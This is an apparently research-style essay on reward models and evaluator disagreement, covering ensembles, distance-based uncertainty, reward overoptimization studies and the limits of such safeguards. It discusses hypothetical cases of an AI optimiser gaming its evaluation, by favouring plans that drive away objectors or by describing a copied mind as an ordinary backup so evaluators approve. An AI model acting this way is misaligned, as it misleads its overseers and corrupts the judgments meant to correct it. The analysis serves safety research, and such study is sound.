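An outcome can produce agreement by changing who judges it. In the village clinic example, 40 of 100 residents might object to replacing the clinic with a van. If 30 of the objectors move closer to a hospital after the clinic closes, only 10 of the remaining 70 residents object, and the chance that two residents disagree falls from 48 to 24 per cent. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind and everyone who answers is sincere. Some of the remaining objectors may then get used to the van, which would reduce disagreement further.

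If an AI penalizes disagreement and counts evaluators' verdicts from after a plan takes effect, plans that drive out or win over the people who object will score higher. This can happen without the AI intending it, because among thousands of plans, the ones that happen to leave only satisfied evaluators will score best.

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, models a related process in a team of twelve people who choose their own replacements. Suppose seven members belong to one group and five to another, and everyone slightly favours applicants from their own group. Seven in every twelve people who leave come from the larger group. If more than seven in every twelve hires also come from that group, its majority tends to grow. In the model, a weaker preference can have this effect when the pool of applicants is larger. The team may become more unanimous without learning anything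 about who does the job well. Giving both groups equal seats on the hiring panel removes the majority's advantage.

The corresponding safeguard for an AI would be to choose the evaluators before the outcome and keep the outcome from changing them. But this would also exclude some legitimate changes of mind. People who opposed interracial marriage may have changed their view after getting to know a married couple, and it would be odd to trust only their earlier opinion. Persuasion by a friend can shift the numbers in the same way as persuasion by an optimiser. Telling them apart requires judging which ways of changing people's minds are acceptable, and evaluators may disagree about that too.

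### How far the remedies reach

Using separately pretrained reward models removes errors that arise by chance in one training run. But Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained all their models on the same collection of text, so the models still shared most of what they had learned. Using models from different companies has helped little so far. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven companies, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, slightly fewer than before.

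Checking against known answers works much better. Rentschler and Roberts told the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the training problems, and this largely prevented the collapse in accuracy. In Zhou's experiments, a judge accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer as it checked, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer before considering the candidate's.

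Both remedies rely on a right answer that someone knows or the judge can work out. Afrin and Shihab used two models from outside the ensemble as independent checks on quality. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.42 for mathematics problems but −0.21 for open-ended prompts, so developers would have had to decide which model to trust.

Consistency tests do not need a right answer. Gorbett and colleagues give evaluators pairs of contradictory claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two evaluators accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. One could test value judgments similarly by asking whether plan A is better than plan B and, separately, whether B is better than A. If all the evaluators answer yes to both, their agreement is unreliable. But this test cannot detect evaluators who are consistently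 wrong. People in 1958, for example, could have opposed interracial marriage without contradicting themselves.

A more varied panel can expose an error that somebody already recognises, but only if it is large enough to include the dissenters. Even then, four dissenters in a hundred barely affect the spread, so an AI would have to consider their reasons as well as count their votes. Training evaluators in the same way undoes much of the benefit of a larger panel. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove only as much bias as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging still removes most of their random noise, so the panel looks much more reliable than it is.

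Time for reflection should help most with verdicts that people form on the spot, because they can compare several descriptions, gather facts and notice that they have no settled view. Yet people who reflect on the same evidence with the same assumptions may simply become more confident in the same mistake. In a loose parallel, when Kohli had the language-model judges reason before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the panel's worth fell from 2.2 votes to 1.9. People may need generations to recognize moral errors, which is a reason to postpone irreversible decisions even when everyone agrees.

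Models can make the same mistake because they all extrapolate far from their data. For these cases, Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far outputs have shifted from the annotated examples. Such a method could flag an outcome that every evaluator approves, but it would not have flagged the consensus of 1958, because marriage was as familiar then as it is now.

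## Combining disagreement with distance

Disagreement gives no warning when all the evaluators overrate an outcome. Adding a measure of distance helps only if it detects something that disagreement misses. In some reward models it can't, because the disagreement between plausible models is itself a distance.

### Disagreement as a distance

Take a reward model that describes each outcome by a list of numbers, its features φ, and predicts the reward θᵀφ, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Before any data arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each human judgment equals the true reward plus normal noise with variance 1. After judgments of outcomes φ₁, …, φₙ, Bayes' rule gives a new normal distribution for the weights, with mean m and covariance matrix

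Σ = (I + φ₁φ₁ᵀ + … + φₙφₙᵀ)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Every θ drawn from this distribution is a plausible model of the evaluators. Their disagreement about a new outcome φ is the variance of their predictions:

E[(θᵀφ − mᵀφ)²] = φᵀ E[(θ − m)(θ − m)ᵀ] φ = φᵀΣφ.

The right-hand side is a squared distance from φ = 0, where every model predicts a reward of 0. The matrix Σ determines the weight of each direction, and directions that evaluators have often judged get little weight.

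Suppose the first feature is the number of people a plan protects from malaria, in some convenient unit, and the second is the number it copies as software. If evaluators have judged 99 local malaria programmes, all at φ = (1, 0), then Σ has 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

| Plan | Features | Straight-line distance from the judged plans | Disagreement, φᵀΣφ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another local malaria programme | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.01 |
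| A much larger malaria programme | (5, 0) | 4 | 0.25 |
| One software copy of a person | (0, 1) | 1.4 | 1 |

The larger programme is a longer step than the copy, but the models disagree about it much less. That matches how people would probably react, though only because one of the features records copying. Without that feature, a malaria programme that also copied one of its patients would have the same features as one that didn't, and the disagreement about it would be 0.01.

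The formula is also odd in that Σ depends on which outcomes the evaluators judged but not on their verdicts. The disagreement about another local programme is therefore 0.01 whether the 99 judgments were unanimous or evenly split.

When annotators compare responses, disagreement between models can even fall fastest on the questions that divide people. *RewardUQ*'s formula for comparisons weights each one in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first response. A comparison with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 and one with p = 0.97 has a weight of 0.03, so an even split reduces the uncertainty more than eight times as much. This weighting is statistically sound, because a near-certain vote reveals little about the size of the difference in scores.

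### Distance inside a reward model

Nobody writes a list of features for a modern reward model. A language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers, and a final layer multiplies these by weights to produce the score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, applied the distance formula to this final layer. If e is the embedding of a response, its uncertainty is

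b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M adds up eeᵀ over all the responses in the comparison data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and b depends on the data and the confidence required. The method needs only one reward model and little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in the score is at most this uncertainty plus a constant, but the proof assumes an infinitely wide network.

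They tested the estimate by training a policy against a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The uncertainty rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially for summaries, and using five such models did not fix this. The three models together had roughly as many parameters as the single reward model, so the result partly reflects the fact that smaller reward models are less accurate.

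Penalising this uncertainty also produced better policies than penalising the small ensemble's disagreement. In evaluations that combined GPT-4's judgments with human labels, the policy trained with the distance-based penalty won 39.5 per cent of comparisons of assistant replies and lost 31 per cent. For summaries, it won 64 per cent and lost 26 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues got still better results with a less pessimistic method, AdvPO. Penalising each response separately assumes the worst weights for that response, even if those weights would raise the score of another. Suppose two equally common responses have embeddings (0, 1) and (0, −1). An error in the second weight raises one reward as much as it lowers the other, so the average is unaffected, but separate penalties would lower both scores. AdvPO instead uses the single set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a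 whole. It beat the separate penalties by 36 to 24.5 per cent on the assistant's replies and by 67 to 30 per cent on summaries.

Xu and colleagues built distance into the preference model itself. Their model, which predicts the difference between two responses' scores, replaces the usual final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model in which a judgment of one case is evidence about another only to the extent that the two are similar. If g is the unadjusted difference in scores, the model predicts

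g / u, where u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

Here φ is a list of 4,096 random cosine functions of the embedding, Σ is again a posterior covariance, and λ is a scaling factor. When a pair is unfamiliar, u is larger and the prediction moves towards an even split. For example, a difference of 2 gives an 88 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the first response if u = 1, but 80 per cent if u = 1.45.

Similarity between embeddings is useful only if different inputs have different embeddings. The technique that Xu and colleagues adapted therefore limits how much the network can distort distances. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, explains that the original technique applies this limit throughout the network, so that distances between embeddings roughly match distances between inputs. Xu and colleagues applied the limit only to a linear layer in the last block of their language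 model, so earlier layers could still give two very different cases nearly the same embedding.

The model is less accurate when it is more uncertain, and it was more uncertain on two benchmarks of new comparisons than on its training data or held-out examples of the same kind. On one benchmark, the model alone was right 68 per cent of the time. Sending the most uncertain 44 per cent of comparisons to a stronger AI judge raised this to 81.9 per cent, while sending the same number at random raised it to 77.1 per cent. The benefit for policy training was less clear. In the run with the most calls to the judge, routing by uncertainty gave a win rate of 29.8 per cent on a standard test, compared with 28.5 per cent for random routing, with margins of error of about two points.

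### Two formulas, opposite rankings

A Gaussian process can rank the malaria programme and the software copy in the opposite order. Suppose the similarity of two cases is e^(−d²/2), where d is the straight-line distance between their features. Xu and colleagues' random cosines approximate this kind of similarity. With the same 99 judgments, noise and prior variance as before, the uncertainty about a new case is 1 − 0.99s², where s is its similarity to the local malaria programmes.

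| Plan | Linear model | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger malaria programme, (5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| One software copy, (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The linear model assumes that protecting five times as many people is worth five times as much, so judgments of small programmes are good evidence about large ones. Without that assumption, the Gaussian process leaves the value of the large programme almost entirely unknown.

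Neither assumption suits every feature. Extending the trend is dangerous for summary length, because reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this partly to ensembles not accounting for distance. For the number of lives saved, the linear model is closer to what people think. Choosing between the formulas therefore requires a view about which values still hold at a larger scale.

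### When one measure rises and the other falls

More data can reduce disagreement without changing distance. Suppose a feature was 0.1 in half of the judged outcomes and −0.1 in the rest. In a new outcome it is 1, ten times its usual size. In the linear model, this feature contributes 0.5 to the disagreement after 100 judgments but only 0.01 after 10,000. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case lies from the average in units of the usual variation, is 10 both times. So with plenty of data, the models can agree about a case far outside the judged outcomes.

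In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) observed a similar effect. They trained the final layer of an image classifier to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated its epistemic uncertainty. With more training images, this uncertainty became a less reliable sign that an image showed something else. They argue that this uncertainty measures doubt about which known label to use, not about whether any of the labels fits.

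*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) instead found that disagreement rose as feature distance fell. The researchers trained three versions of a language model on AI-labelled comparisons, each tied more tightly than the last to a reference policy. They then trained each version further on school mathematics problems, using the scores of three reward models. From the loosest version to the tightest, the distance between the responses and the average of the reward models' training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while the standard deviation of the reward models' scores rose from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

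This could happen because the average of the data may be unlike any example in it. If half of the training responses are very short and half are very long, a medium-length response is close to the average even though nobody has judged one like it. Reward models could easily disagree about it.

The evidence is weak, however. Three conditions will fall in a predicted order one time in six by chance, so the reported p-values of less than 0.05 cannot be right. All the models belong to one family. According to the description of the procedure, the researchers measured distance before the further training, but the disagreement figures are averages taken during it, so the two may not describe the same responses.

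The text also contradicts the figures. Sahoo and colleagues report that the most tightly tied version stayed closest to the training data, yet they conclude that tighter training pushes responses out of that data. In one proposition they state that a tighter tie cannot increase the variety of a policy's responses, but they derive the reverse in the proof, and the measured variety hardly changed. The study is a reason to test whether disagreement and distance can move in opposite directions, but it is not good evidence that they usually do.

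### Requiring both to be low

The simplest combined rule treats an outcome as familiar only if both disagreement and distance are low. Whether the malaria and software-copy cases count as familiar under this rule depends on how one measures disagreement and distance.

| Measures that must both be low | Eliminating malaria | One software copy of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Physical distance, disagreement among people | Excluded as too distant | Excluded as too divisive |
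| Physical distance, disagreement between models | Excluded as too distant | Allowed if every model treats it as an ordinary backup |
| Feature distance in the linear model, disagreement among people | Allowed | Excluded as too divisive |
| Feature distance in the Gaussian process, disagreement among people | Excluded as too distant | Excluded on both counts |

Disagreement among people already gives the right answer in both cases, since people widely support eliminating malaria and are likely to be divided over the copy. Adding distance either changes nothing or excludes the malaria plan. The rule can help only with outcomes that evaluators wrongly agree about.

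Distance could be substantially useful where evaluators agree. In the earlier example of 1,000 outcomes, evaluators agreed on 830, of which 20 were unsettled. Suppose a measure of distance flags 15 of those 20, along with 200 of the 810 settled outcomes. That leaves 615 outcomes, of which 5, or 0.8 per cent, are unsettled, compared with 2.4 per cent before. However, the AI can't pursue the 200 settled outcomes that were flagged, and an optimiser may still pick one of the remaining 5 unsettled outcomes if it has the highest score. If distance misses the same 20 outcomes as disagreement does, the AI gives up settled outcomes without avoiding any more unsettled ones.

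The rule would disproportionately exclude the largest improvements that nearly everyone wants, such as ending a disease or making clean energy very cheap, because a large benefit usually requires a large change. It would also have the drawback of never trying the unfamiliar, and if the world is changing anyway, it might leave no acceptable option.

Adding the two scores would be more lenient, because very low disagreement could make up for a large distance. Li and colleagues tested such a sum for detecting unfamiliar images, adding a classifier's feature distance to its lack of confidence. For some models, the sum did better than either score alone on one set of images, but it had no clear advantage on two others. Both scores fail when the classifier's features don't separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

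The two measures may be more useful if they trigger different precautions. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based methods were better at spotting unfamiliar inputs, while methods based on a network's confidence were better at spotting wrong predictions. Rejecting every unfamiliar input could make the overall system less accurate, because the network handles some of them correctly. Similarly, the large distance in the malaria case is a reason to check the forecasts and start in one region, where people can see the side effects before going further. It is not a reason to doubt that ending malaria is good. A small pilot would not settle the disagreement over the software copy, which calls for a decision about values.

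### The metric comes back

Physical distance requires someone to choose which features of the world matter, and the combined rule fully reintroduces that problem. With feature distance, the reward model learns its features from human judgments, so no one has to choose them directly, but they depend on how the model is trained, and different training can give very different distances.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model whose embedding keeps information that helps predict people's preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. They had GPT-4 identify responses that exploited the reward model. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, these responses had an unusually large Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses in this embedding. The pattern was absent in a standard reward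 model. An earlier paper on the method, *InfoRM* (2024), shows responses that were outliers in a standard model's embedding but did not exploit the model.

Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty. When GPT-4 judged one language model's responses, adding the penalty made little difference to helpfulness. The version with the penalty won 28.2 per cent of comparisons against the version without it and lost 24.2 per cent. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 39.2 per cent and lost 16.3 per cent. Even without the penalty, the new reward model beat an ensemble with a variance penalty on helpfulness, winning 48.7 per cent of comparisons and losing 15.6 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning better features rather than from penalising distance.

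*RewardUQ* also found that the linear Bayesian model's performance depends on its embeddings. The comparison included this model and several kinds of ensemble, and scored each method on whether it was confident when right and unsure when wrong. The linear model did best in most settings when its embeddings came from a language model already trained to judge responses. With embeddings from a general-purpose model, it did worse than methods that retrained the whole network.

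Discarding information that has not mattered so far is risky when the aim is to notice something new. If no past comparison depended on whether a file was a person, training does not push a reward model to represent the difference, and may erase it along with other irrelevant information. The software copy would then have almost the same embedding as an ordinary backup. Li and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its training data contained no dogs, yet when a dog image was paired with one from a training class, the network's feature distance ranked the dog as more unfamiliar only 54 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent.

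Larger networks learn more features, but they don't remove the problem. Li and colleagues found that even a very large network, trained on images from across the internet, had features that failed to separate some new images from familiar ones. Keeping only the features that best revealed one kind of new image improved detection of that kind by more than 10 percentage points on average. It could also make detection of other kinds worse, so the best metric depended on which kinds would appear.

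Evaluators can supply some of what the embedding lacks. An evaluator who learns that a file contains a working copy of someone's mind doesn't need a past comparison to see why that might matter. But someone has to tell them. If the AI describes the file as a backup, the evaluators may all approve, the reward models may agree with them, and the physical and feature distances may both be small.
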